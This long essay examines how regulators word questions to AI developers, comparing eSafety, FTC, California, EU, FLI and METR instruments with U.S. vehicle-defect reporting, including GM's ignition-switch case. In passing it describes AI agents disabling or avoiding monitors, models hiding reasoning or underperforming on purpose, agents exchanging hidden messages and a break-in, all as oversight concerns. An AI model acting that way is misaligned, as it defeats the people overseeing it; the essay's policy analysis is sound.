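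The numerical questions let eSafety compare companies, though the figures did not always cover the same kind of content. TikTok reported a median response time of five minutes for user reports about public content, and Discord reported 13 hours for direct messages. The explanations gave reasons that a plain "no" would have left out. For example, Discord did not look for child abuse in livestreams because it considered this "prohibitively expensive".

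### Four AI companion companies

In October 2025, eSafety sent notices with similar questions to Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. The notices covered July to September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes questions about age checks, staff, the AI models behind each service, training data, testing, and how the companies screened users' messages and the chatbots' replies. The notices also defined technical terms such as "red-teaming" and "error rate".

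Questions about concrete facts produced clear answers. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety and moderation, Chai had the equivalent of 6.5, and the other two companies had no one dedicated to the work. But when eSafety asked whether the companies considered child sexual abuse material and self-harm material unlawful or harmful, all four said yes, and it is hard to imagine any company answering otherwise.

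Other answers were difficult to compare because the companies had read the questions differently or because eSafety had relied on the companies' own rules:

- **User reports.** eSafety asked how many reports each company had confirmed as breaches of its terms of service. Character.AI counted 3,164 about pornography. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography, so this measure could not show how much of it users had complained about. A company with looser rules will look better on such a count.
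- **Training data.** When eSafety asked how the companies screened it, Character.AI and Chai answered about both the initial training of their models and later fine-tuning, while Chub AI and Nomi answered only about fine-tuning. Separate rows for the two stages would have exposed the gap.
- **Safety frameworks.** eSafety gave the companies a list of frameworks and testing techniques and asked which they used. All four used red-teaming and none used any of the listed frameworks, but Character.AI added that its operations did "align with the underlying principles".

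The least successful question was a request for the error rate and confidence score of each tool the companies used to detect harmful material. Chub AI had neither figure. Nomi had once recorded them for some tools but no longer did. Chai rated its error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI replied that its methods did not produce an error rate, but that it measured precision and recall, among other things. In its report, eSafety does not comment on how well the tools worked.

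Character.AI's measures would have been more useful than the error rate eSafety requested, which the notice defined as the percentage of a model's predictions that are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are about self-harm. A filter that never flags anything makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 1%. A filter that catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 200 harmless messages makes 210 mistakes, an error rate of 2.1%, so it looks worse. Recall, the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, is 0% for the first filter and 90% for the second. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is about 31% for the second. A regulator needs both recall and precision, and can calculate them if it asks for the numbers of harmful messages caught, harmful messages missed, harmless messages flagged and harmless messages passed.

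These answers also show a weakness in the "to the extent capable" rule. A company that stops measuring something can truthfully reply that it does not have the figure. An agency can address this by giving notice that it will ask for the same figure next time, if it has the power to make the company start measuring.

Around the time of the notices, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and closed its chat service to Australians under 18. Chai ended free access in Australia, and Nomi improved its detection of child abuse and self-harm material. It is hard to tell how much of this the questions caused. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October, two weeks before the formal notices, although eSafety links the decision to its contact with the companies. Chai dated its change to 8 March 2026, the day before most of Australia's new rules on age-restricted material took effect.

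### The FTC's order to chatbot companies

The Federal Trade Commission's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), sent to seven companies that September, is longer and more varied. It has 23 numbered demands, many with several sub-parts, and gave the companies 45 days to respond. The table sorts the demands by the form of answer required.

| Form | Example | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
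| List | "list the 100 most popular AI Companion Characters" | Very little, since the FTC specifies how to rank them |
| Identify each | "Identify each individual or entity having an ownership interest" | Very little, since the order defines "Identify" |
| Describe | "Describe in Detail any age-based access restrictions" | What to emphasise and how much to write |
| Supply figures | "total new Subscribers", by month and age group | How to count unclear cases |
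| Supply a sample | "a representative sample of Outputs" | Which examples to include |
| Supply documents | "Documents sufficient to show" a stated fact | Which documents are sufficient |

The definitions limit some of these choices. A company told to "Describe in Detail" must explain each important change during the period, when it took effect and why the company made it. It could not have replied that it "no longer" had a feature without giving the date.

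The FTC's requests for figures are also well designed. It asked for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of users' chat session lengths. An average could conceal a small group of people who talk to a chatbot for hours. If 90 sessions last five minutes and ten last three hours, the median is five minutes and the average is 22.5 minutes, but the 95th percentile is three hours.

The demand for samples is weaker because the company selects the chatbot replies and the order does not define "representative". A company could choose every hundredth reply or pick 50 by hand, and defend either sample as representative. The FTC could have specified the selection method and the sample size, or at least asked each company to explain how it chose the replies.

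In one demand, the FTC effectively asks for a complete list of harmful replies. For each "instance of an Output that You have associated with a Negative Impact", the company must give the date, the user's age group, the type of harm and what it did in response. The definition of a negative impact includes "any actual or potential adverse effect", and the demand has no time limit, so a large company could have a vast number of cases to report. But a reply counts only if the company has linked it to a harm, so a company that never looks for harm may have nothing to report. The FTC partly makes up for this by also asking for all relevant user complaints, which don't depend on the company's monitoring.

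The FTC also gave instructions for incomplete answers. A company must supply whatever it has and "explain in what respects and why the answer is incomplete". Within 14 days, it must identify any question that it cannot fully answer because someone else holds the information, and name whoever does. An official who prepared the report or supervised its preparation must swear to it. These instructions would have dealt with most of X's blank boxes without a follow-up letter. The FTC also encouraged companies to discuss narrowing any demand that was broader than the agency needed. This is a sensible safeguard in an order this size, but it lets companies try to negotiate their way out of awkward questions.

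### Subpoenas for documents

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic while investigating possible consumer-protection violations. The agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

Documents give a regulator different evidence from questionnaire answers. Employees wrote them before anyone knew that a regulator would read them, so they may contain doubts and disagreements that a lawyer would leave out of a prepared answer. The 2025 order also demanded all documents about concerns that employees had raised. But an agency that asks for documents has to find the important facts itself, perhaps among thousands of emails, and some facts will be missing, such as the number of unmonitored test runs if nobody at the company counted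 them. A broad demand for documents therefore suits an investigation of what a company knew and when, but it would be a poor way to compare thirty developers or to follow one from quarter to quarter.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose an agency wants to know whether Northfield, the invented developer, keeps a proper watch on its AI agents. A first draft might be:

> How does Northfield ensure that its AI agents are properly monitored?

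Northfield could answer that it takes a layered approach to oversight, led by an experienced safety team. This may be true, but it tells the agency almost nothing. The wording also implies that the agents are properly monitored, much like the buyer who suggested that the iPod had no problems. The agency should name the failure it is worried about and ask for a number:

> How many agent runs took place without proper monitoring between 1 January and 30 June 2026?

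Northfield can answer "zero" if it had none, but it also gets to decide what "proper" means. The agency can replace the word with a condition that Northfield can check in its records:

> For how many agent runs between 1 January and 30 June 2026 did neither a person nor an automated monitor check the full log within 24 hours?

This still asks for a single total, which would hide a gap in one part of the company, just as Google's combined answers did. It also leaves out why the gaps occurred and whether the monitor catches anything when it does check. A finished version could read:

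> An agent run is one task, from the first instruction to the last action, in which a model could run commands or use the internet. A run is unchecked if neither a person nor an automated monitor checked its full log within 24 hours of the last action.
>
> 1. For 1 January to 30 June 2026, state the total number of agent runs and the number of unchecked runs in (a) training, (b) testing and (c) use by Northfield's staff. Enter a number or "not recorded" in every space.
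> 2. Did any run go unchecked because (a) an employee switched off the monitor, (b) the monitor broke down, (c) the monitor did not cover the system in use, or (d) the model disabled or avoided the monitor? Answer yes, no or "not known" for each. For each yes, state the number of runs and describe the one in which the model took the most actions.
> 3. In Northfield's most recent test of the monitor, how many logs contained unsafe actions, and how many of those did the monitor flag? How many logs were harmless, and how many of those did it flag? If Northfield has never tested the monitor, say so.
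> 4. For each "not recorded" or "not known", explain why Northfield lacks the information and list any records that would help estimate it.
> 5. Describe any other failure of monitoring during this period.

The last item is deliberately general. Minson and colleagues point out that general questions are still useful when the asker does not know what to ask about. Northfield has to answer the specific questions first, so it cannot use the general one to avoid them.

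Suppose Northfield checks every test run within an hour but keeps no count of unchecked runs in training. It could have answered the first draft by describing its testing in detail, without mentioning training. It would have to write "not recorded" beside training on the finished form and explain why.

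## Open descriptions compared with fixed items in AI safety reports

An agency has to know which facts it wants before it can write a form like Northfield's. Telling a company to "describe" or "summarise" its safety work is easier, but the company then decides what goes into the report. AI laws use both methods, sometimes in the same document.

### What California requires

A frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an online collection of AI laws, shows that the report has seven fixed items:

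- the developer's website
- a way to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A company could copy most of the items the act requires of every frontier developer from its marketing material, and none of them concerns dangerous capabilities or test results. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their safety frameworks. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million can therefore comply without mentioning safety tests. The act specifies exactly what developers must report about the languages a model supports, but is vague about what they must report on whether it could help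 someone build a weapon.

The sentence "We assessed the model for biological risk and it did not reach our threshold" would arguably count as a summary of both an assessment and its result. The California Assembly committee acknowledged in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. The developer also writes the safety framework that determines which assessments there are to summarise. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, cybersecurity and internal use, but the developer can cover any one of them in a single sentence.

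The act's rule on redactions shows another weakness of summaries. A developer that removes information to protect trade secrets or security must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But a developer that never put an unfavorable result in the summary has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. If the act had a fixed item for that result, readers could see that it was missing.

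California's incident report combines fixed items with open descriptions. The company gives the date and states whether the incident involved internal use, then explains in its own words what happened and why it qualifies. California could use these reports to count incidents by month and by whether they involved internal use. Any finer comparison, such as by how long a model was out of control, would depend on what each company wrote.

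### The EU's form and its risk report

The EU's Code of Practice has many more fixed items. In its *Model Documentation Form*, a provider enters facts about a model's design, training data, computing power and energy use, many of them as ticks, dates or numbers. Most descriptions have a recommended length, such as 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on its training. If a provider cannot estimate energy use because a supplier holds the data, it may enter "N/A" but should say what kind of information it lacks.

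The precision of an answer depends on who will read it. The AI Office can obtain the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) to two significant figures, while national authorities and companies that build products on the model get a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. Varying the precision in this way partly answers the objection that exact figures would reveal trade secrets, and it would be hard to do with free text. The AI Office sees the form only on request, and may request only the items it strictly needs at the time.

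The form does not cover dangerous capabilities or incidents. The European Commission (2025) notes that the extra documentation for models with systemic risk comes under the Code's Safety and Security chapter. That chapter also requires a Safety and Security Model Report, which consists mostly of open descriptions. In it, the provider describes the risks it identified, justifies its decision to go ahead with the model, and explains how it tested the model and what it found.

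One much more specific requirement in the Model Report is that providers include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant test. This makes it harder for them to show only flattering examples. But if a model gave a dangerous answer in one run out of ten, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including one.

### Chemical and biological tests

Companies were publishing reports on their safety tests before any of these laws applied, and those reports show what companies include when they can choose. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three such reports against STREAM, a checklist they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out between April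 and June 2025, before the checklist existed.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

1. what threat the test is relevant to
2. how its designers built and scored it
3. how the testers drew out the model's abilities, known as elicitation
4. how well the model did
5. how human experts, or some other comparison, did
6. how the company interpreted the results

For most tests, two of the three authors independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled any disagreements and invited the companies to respond.

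The overall count is 23 criteria because some, such as those for human and automated grading, are alternatives. Each of 16 criteria was at least partly satisfied by at least one report for at least one test, but no report came close to satisfying 16 for any single test. OpenAI's report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google's was five of 19.

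The companies left out different information even when they used the same test. All three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google gave the margin of error for its score but not the human experts' results, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' results but not the margin of error. A regulator could use such differences when drafting a form, because a company can hardly claim that it can't provide an item a competitor has published.

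Missing details can change what a score appears to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini came out ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the rest. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

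OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% on it while o1 scored 35%. A form with a single box for the score would not have revealed this difference, so it would also need a box for the version of the test.

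None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Readers could learn little from Anthropic's private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge, for example, because without a sample question they could not tell whether the questions required difficult reasoning or only recall of facts.

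The sample was only three reports, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. Other developers had published less or nothing. The authors had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so the gaps may since have narrowed.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models began publishing the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. Researchers score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses the sources of its training data. For the first edition, they used information companies had already published, and the average score was 37. For the May 2024 edition, they asked developers to report on each indicator. The companies disclosed facts they had not published before, and the average rose to 58.

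In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had also revised the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the drop cannot all be attributed to growing secrecy. A regulator that revises a form can keep results comparable by leaving a core set of items unchanged, or by collecting answers to both versions for one reporting period.

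### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey of 35 questions in April 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Most were multiple-choice questions about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had replied for every earlier edition.

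The five companies that replied to the survey also received the five highest overall grades in the index. This is partly a result of the method, because replying is one of the 37 indicators and the reviewers had more evidence about the companies that replied. Safer companies may also have been more willing to reply because they have less to hide.

The fixed questions drew out some facts that a company would probably not volunteer in a general description. OpenAI answered that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if a model exceeded the company's own "unacceptable-risk" threshold, and that outside evaluators had finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

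The tick boxes exposed narrower gaps. The institute listed five kinds of concern and asked which ones each company's whistleblowing policy explicitly covered. Anthropic and Meta ticked all five. OpenAI did not tick the one about misleading regulators and other outsiders about AI capabilities. An agency that relies on developers' reports would want to know about that gap, and would probably have missed it if OpenAI had instead written a paragraph about its commitment to an open culture.

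Several questions also had a "None of the above" option. It works like a nil return, because a company that ticks it states that it has none of the listed measures.

Companies could avoid the fixed answers by choosing "Other" and writing in a text box. Google DeepMind did this when asked about notifying authorities, quoting its safety framework, under which "we aim to share relevant information" with governments in some circumstances. That leaves unclear whether Google has to notify anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic also chose "Other" when the institute asked which of five emergency measures companies had in place. Anthropic supplied links to its policies. OpenAI described its emergency planning at length but did not mention whether it had held a live drill in the past year, which was one of the five measures.

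The Future of Life Institute had asked companies many of the same questions in 2025, when Z.ai was called Zhipu AI. Comparing the two years' answers shows how much easier fixed items are to follow over time than open descriptions.

| Question | Answer in 2025 | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Has Z.ai held a live emergency drill in the past 12 months? | Not ticked | Ticked |
| What is the status of Z.ai's safety framework? | Published, with implementation in progress | Not published yet |
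| What emergency measures does OpenAI have? | Free text | Almost the same free text |

Unless Z.ai withdrew its framework, at least one of its answers about it must be wrong or rest on a different reading of the question, so a regulator would know at once what to ask next. OpenAI's two answers are nearly identical paragraphs, which could mean that nothing had changed or that somebody had reused last year's text, so they give a regulator no such lead. Stock phrases cause a similar problem in companies' financial filings.

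A comment beside a fixed answer can be useful, as long as the company also gives the answer. The institute asked whether companies had released the same version of their latest model that they had tested. Google ticked the option for companies that had changed the model and described every change in their documentation. It commented that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro had left out some "very minor" changes, but that the option was accurate for its fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considered its last new flagship. Without the comment, readers could have wrongly concluded that Google had documented every change to 3.1 Pro.

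The institute cannot check the companies' answers, so it has to assume they are true. A regulator with inspection powers could ask for the emergency plan or the date of the drill.

### METR's checklist for GPT-5

METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, used fixed assertions to decide how far it could trust its own tests. In 2025 it assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could cause a catastrophic loss of control. METR could measure what the model did, but only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. If that training had taught the model to hide its abilities or its reasoning, METR's measurements might have been falsely reassuring.

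METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to the *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. The public cannot see exactly what OpenAI asserted about GPT-5, because, according to Lucas Sato of METR, the published report omitted specific wording and further details from the checklist. Sato added that none of the report's redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

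METR published more about the assertions behind its assessment of a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR paired each assumption that its conclusions depended on with a summary of what OpenAI had told it. Four of the five pairs were, in shortened form:

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
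| The model is not suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The measured capabilities fit the trend expected from the increase in training compute |
| The results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts them, and has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety work, and people oversee any security-critical tasks it performs |

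In the fifth pair, OpenAI gave METR confidential information about its assumptions for forecasting progress.

With specific assertions from OpenAI, METR can work out which conclusions to revisit if an assertion turns out to be false. An employee who worked on training could also recognise a false assertion about it. METR could not have used a general assurance that OpenAI "takes evaluation integrity seriously" to tell which of its assumptions were safe, and nobody could have disproved it.

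METR did not verify the assertions, and several are limited in ways that favor OpenAI. For example, OpenAI could have known of a technique that raised performance by 30% and decided that this did not count as "drastically" improving it. A regulator could replace "drastically" with a percentage. It should also check that every answer names the right model, since one assertion in METR's summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refers to GPT-5.

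OpenAI gave updated answers to some of METR's questions when METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR cautioned that the public should not treat the assessment as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A regulator could use a similar checklist without giving the company a veto, and could punish false assertions.

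### How fixed items go out of date

The Future of Life Institute's survey was partly out of date when companies received it. Its questions about outside testing concerned each company's most capable public model, but the accompanying list still named GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google answered about Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so a company could satisfy every criterion without reporting anything about hacking.

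Items in a statute are harder to replace. Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the contents of the transparency report. If the report's seven items become useless, the legislature will have to notice this itself. An agency that can set the items by rule can respond faster, and New York's new office may have that power.

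Developers can also satisfy an item while revealing very little. If a form requires "a human comparison", a developer could test two students and enter their average. STREAM deals with this by setting a minimum for partial credit and a higher standard for full credit. A regulator could similarly specify who counts as an expert and how many must take the test.

Free text can reveal facts that the drafter did not know to ask for. In the 2026 survey, the institute asked which principles companies supported for keeping a model's reasoning readable. Alongside its answer, OpenAI mentioned that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training. Grading a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide bad intentions. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of harm to monitoring. The survey had no tick box for reporting whether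 a company had broken the principles it supported.

OpenAI had published that finding before the survey. The company used the general comment box at the end of the survey to describe its research grants, policy proposals and bug-bounty programme. A regulator that leaves such a box completely open should expect a lot of publicity in the answers.

### Adding an open question

The two forms work best together if the company must complete the fixed items first and the open question asks specifically for bad news. An agency could replace California's "summaries" of test results with the following:

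> For each test of dangerous capabilities, the developer shall name the exact version of the model tested and state whether it is the version released. The developer shall state the number of questions, the answer format, the number of runs and the score. It shall also state how human experts scored on the same version of the test, or explain why no such score exists. It shall state what score would have led it to rate the risk higher, and when it chose that score. It shall submit a numbered list of the test questions, from which the agency will choose five at random, and shall supply the model's answers to those five. A comment may accompany an answer but may not replace it. The developer shall also describe any other test result, unexplained behaviour or disagreement among staff that might lead a reader to rate the risk higher, or state that there is none.

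Most of the fixed items are based on gaps that Reed and colleagues found. The researchers suggest that companies may have withheld sample questions because the questions could help an attacker or end up in future models' training data. Neither concern matters much when companies report to an agency that keeps their responses confidential and secure.

The last item covers what a drafter could not have foreseen. In its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR treated OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring as reassuring, partly because the monitoring had caught incidents that OpenAI then shared. Twenty days later, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A checklist written in June would probably have had no item on agents using a shared message board. A question about "unexplained behaviour" would still have covered the irregular activity that OpenAI had detected in May, if OpenAI had not yet found the cause.

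A company can still answer "none" because nobody looked, or because it considers the behaviour explained. The agency should therefore compare companies' answers to the open question. If two developers report agents sending each other hidden messages, the agency can add a fixed item about hidden messages to the next form, and the developers that did not mention any will have to answer it.

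## Lessons from vehicle, medical-device and consumer-product reporting

American makers of cars, medical devices and consumer products have reported safety problems to federal agencies for decades. The form of the reports differs by industry, and later investigations have shown what some companies knew when they filed them. AI regulators do not yet have a comparable record.

### Early-warning reports on vehicles

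Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act in 2000, after a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, set out the details in *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002). Every quarter, a large carmaker must send NHTSA:

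- the number of vehicles it has made, by model
- an entry for each claim or notice alleging that a defect caused a death or injury
- the number of warranty claims, consumer complaints, property-damage claims and field reports for each of 25 categories, such as steering, air bags and fire
- copies of many of the field reports, in which staff or representatives describe something that went wrong with a vehicle

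For deaths and injuries, NHTSA requests a complete list, then picks some entries and asks the carmaker for details: the claim, the police report, data from the car's event recorder and the carmaker's view of the cause. According to NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), the agency followed up on every fatal incident reported in 2021, but on only 18% of incidents with injuries and no deaths.

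NHTSA receives only totals for complaints and warranty claims, and these have been much less useful. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*, a 2015 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, reported that carmakers had to sort a car's components, which may number more than 15,000, into 24 categories. A faulty air-bag part inside a seat could go under air bags, seats or the electrical system. When carmakers asked which category to use, NHTSA let them decide.

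Sorting complaints inconsistently can hide a defect, even by accident. Suppose each category normally receives about 100 complaints a quarter, and chance moves that number by about ten. A defect that adds 40 complaints to one category will stand out. If the company spreads those 40 evenly over four categories, each rises by ten, which looks like an ordinary quarter.

NHTSA staff told the auditors that certain manufacturers also skewed the sorting by avoiding the word "fire" in field reports and writing phrases such as "strange odor" instead. NHTSA had the power to inspect companies' records but had never used it to check early-warning reports, and the head of its defects office said the agency relied on the "honor system". Its requests for the documents behind the totals fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014, as its workload grew.

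Honda left 1,729 death and injury claims out of its reports over 11 years. NHTSA staff had asked the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until Honda reported the omission itself in October 2014. Honda then paid $70 million in fines for its reporting failures. A maker of recreational vehicles filed nothing for about ten years, although NHTSA had noticed the missing reports in 2004.

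### The General Motors ignition switch

From 2003, General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee knocked the keys. The engine then cut out, along with the power steering, power brakes and air bags. Regulators later found that GM had known of a problem since 2001, but it only admitted to a defect and recalled 2.6 million vehicles in 2014. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

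NHTSA had been receiving information about the defect throughout. Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent the agency about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the recalled models. The Inspector General's auditors found that GM had reported very similar problems under different headings.

| Document | What it described | GM's category |
|---|---|---|
| Field report on a Chevrolet Cobalt, March 2005 | An employee's knee hit the key holder and the car stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
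| Service bulletin on several models, February 2007 | The key could turn by accident and cut electrical power | Steering |
| Field report on a Pontiac Solstice, May 2007 | The ignition turned off when an employee's knee hit items on the key ring | Electrical |
| Report of a fatal Cobalt crash in Wisconsin | A police report said the key had probably turned, which stopped the air bags from deploying | None of the listed systems |

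The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, found that GM's early-warning entries for the Cobalt listed the component as "Unknown" for four deaths. Such a code is sometimes accurate, but a company can also use it to avoid naming a part, so drafters should require companies to explain each time they use it.

NHTSA also failed to use the information it had, so better categories alone would not have been enough. GM gave it the Wisconsin police report in June 2007. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, but neither noted the trooper's explanation. The agency's staff had assumed the problem was an air-bag fault. In June 2005, a Cobalt owner had written to NHTSA blaming the ignition switch for three stalls and adding, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one." By 2014, a single employee was doing the first review of about 330 consumer complaints a day, spending seconds on each and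 setting about 90% of them aside.

### Answers to the death inquiries

NHTSA used follow-up letters called death inquiries to ask carmakers what had caused fatal crashes. Answering was optional, and most carmakers declined, as Mays (2014) reported in a summary of a New York Times investigation.

GM's replies to NHTSA show how little information an answer can contain. In 2004 a Saturn Ion ran into a tree in Texas, killing a passenger, Gene Erickson. GM told NHTSA that there might not be enough reliable information to assess the cause, that legal privilege might prevent it from disclosing anything, and that it had not assessed the cause. A month earlier, a GM engineer had concluded that the car had most likely lost power, according to *Documents show GM as evasive* (2014), a New York Times report reprinted by the Bend Bulletin. The driver, Candice Anderson, had meanwhile pleaded guilty to criminally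 negligent homicide. In other cases, GM wrote only that it "opts not to respond."

The Toledo Blade (2014) counted at least 23 fatal crashes involving the recalled models after May 2009, and GM had reported them through the early-warning system. The regulator therefore had a complete list of the crashes but lacked the one fact that would have connected them.

A company could truthfully say "We have not assessed the cause" as an institution even if one of its engineers had worked it out. A drafter can avoid this problem by asking about documents and people instead of the company's official position, for example: "List every document in which an employee or contractor gave an opinion on the cause, with its date and author." GM would have had to list the engineer's evaluation or falsely present an incomplete list as complete. If GM had listed the document but considered it privileged, NHTSA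 would at least have known that it existed.

Nobody senior at GM seems to have taken responsibility for its replies to the death inquiries. At a U.S. Senate hearing in July 2014, GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, said he had never seen the inquiries and did not know who was the most senior person to have seen them. The chief executive, Mary Barra, believed that an engineering group called Product Investigations had written the answers. She told the senators that inquiries would now go to a vice president, who would bring them to her. Regulators can require senior sign-off without waiting for a company to reorganise, by specifying in the request the rank of the person who must sign the reply.

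In a later review of its own conduct, quoted in Claims Journal's *Auto Safety Agency Plans Aggressive Enforcement of Auto Recalls* (2015), NHTSA found that GM had withheld information and used "evasive techniques". It also accepted part of the blame, because its own staff had analysed GM's incomplete responses "rather than push back and request more information". NHTSA had made the question about causes compulsory in 2014, shortly before the New York Times published its investigation.

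### 107 questions and a daily fine

After the recall, NHTSA used a much stronger instrument, a *Special Order* (2014) dated 4 March that required GM to answer 107 questions by 3 April. A company officer had to swear that GM had searched diligently for the relevant documents and that its answers were complete and correct.

NHTSA's questions were specific. For example, it already knew that GM had approved one change to the switch's design, and asked whether there had been any others.

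GM did not answer that question, AP reported, and NHTSA's chief counsel called it "deeply troubling" that the company was "unwilling or unable" to do so. Because NHTSA had shown what it already knew, the public could easily see what GM had left out.

GM said it had answered nearly 65% of the questions by the deadline (Fox Business' *NHTSA Fines GM for Late Response to Questions*). It had also sent about 271,000 pages of documents, not all of them relevant according to NHTSA. Gardner Business Media's *GM Fined for Late Report on Ignition Switch Recall* reports that GM argued it could not answer the rest until its internal investigation was finished, and that NHTSA dismissed this as irrelevant to GM's legal duty. NHTSA's counsel wrote that a complete response meant GM "fully and substantively answers all questions and produces all responsive documents" (Autoblog, 2014). This definition would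 have been more useful in the order itself.

NHTSA fined GM $7,000 for each day that its response remained incomplete, and the total had reached $28,000 when Fortune (2014) reported it on 9 April. GM had made $3.2 billion the year before, or $7,000 about every 70 seconds. The order capped the fines at $35 million, which GM would have taken nearly 14 years to reach at that rate.

In May, GM agreed to pay $35 million for failing to notify NHTSA of the defect within five working days. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the daily fine continued until GM handed over the report of its internal investigation. Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record* lists the total as $441,000, which equals 63 days of fines. The agreement gave GM until 14 August to produce its customer complaints and field reports, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims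 Related to Ignition Switch Recall*, so the fine stopped about ten weeks before the last documents were due.

GM's daily fine was $7,000 whether it had left one question unanswered or 38. A fine for each unanswered question would have put more pressure on the company. With about 38 questions outstanding, $7,000 per question would have cost GM $266,000 a day at first, and each answer would have reduced the bill. GM would also have had less reason to answer the easy questions and leave the hard ones.

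### From totals to individual incidents

After reviewing two decades of early-warning reports, NHTSA concluded in 2023 that totals of consumer complaints and field reports were the least useful part of the system, although companies found them burdensome to produce. Copies of field reports and individual death and injury claims were among the most useful. NHTSA proposed collecting data on individual incidents for almost everything except warranty claims, most of it monthly.

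This is evidence against relying on totals in regular reports, as the revised Northfield notice partly does. An agency that has a line for every case can count the cases itself, in any categories it likes, and recount them if a category turns out to be badly chosen, but it cannot recover the individual cases from a total. A drafter should therefore ask for totals only if the cases are too numerous to send individually, as blocked escape attempts by AI agents may be, or if the agency needs only the number, such as the number of test runs.

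According to NHTSA's review, carmakers had to count warranty claims for repairs they had offered to every owner of a model, whether or not the car had failed. A successful repair campaign therefore looked like a surge in failures and set off NHTSA's statistical alarms. An AI developer that searches its old logs more thoroughly could produce a similar false surge unless the form records the date of each incident separately from the date the company found it.

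Some of the other proposals address gaps that GM had exploited or that made its reports harder to read:

- Companies would add a description of each claim, the severity of the injury and a note of what evidence exists.
- If a company withheld a field report as privileged, it would have to supply a summary of the information that was not privileged.
- Every two months, certain manufacturers would list the safety problems they were evaluating internally, before deciding whether there was a defect.

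The list of internal evaluations would be the most valuable item to an AI regulator because it would show what a developer was worried about before the developer had settled on an explanation. Having to list evaluations might also discourage staff from opening them, so NHTSA would need to define an evaluation by what staff do, such as testing a returned part, rather than by what the company calls it.

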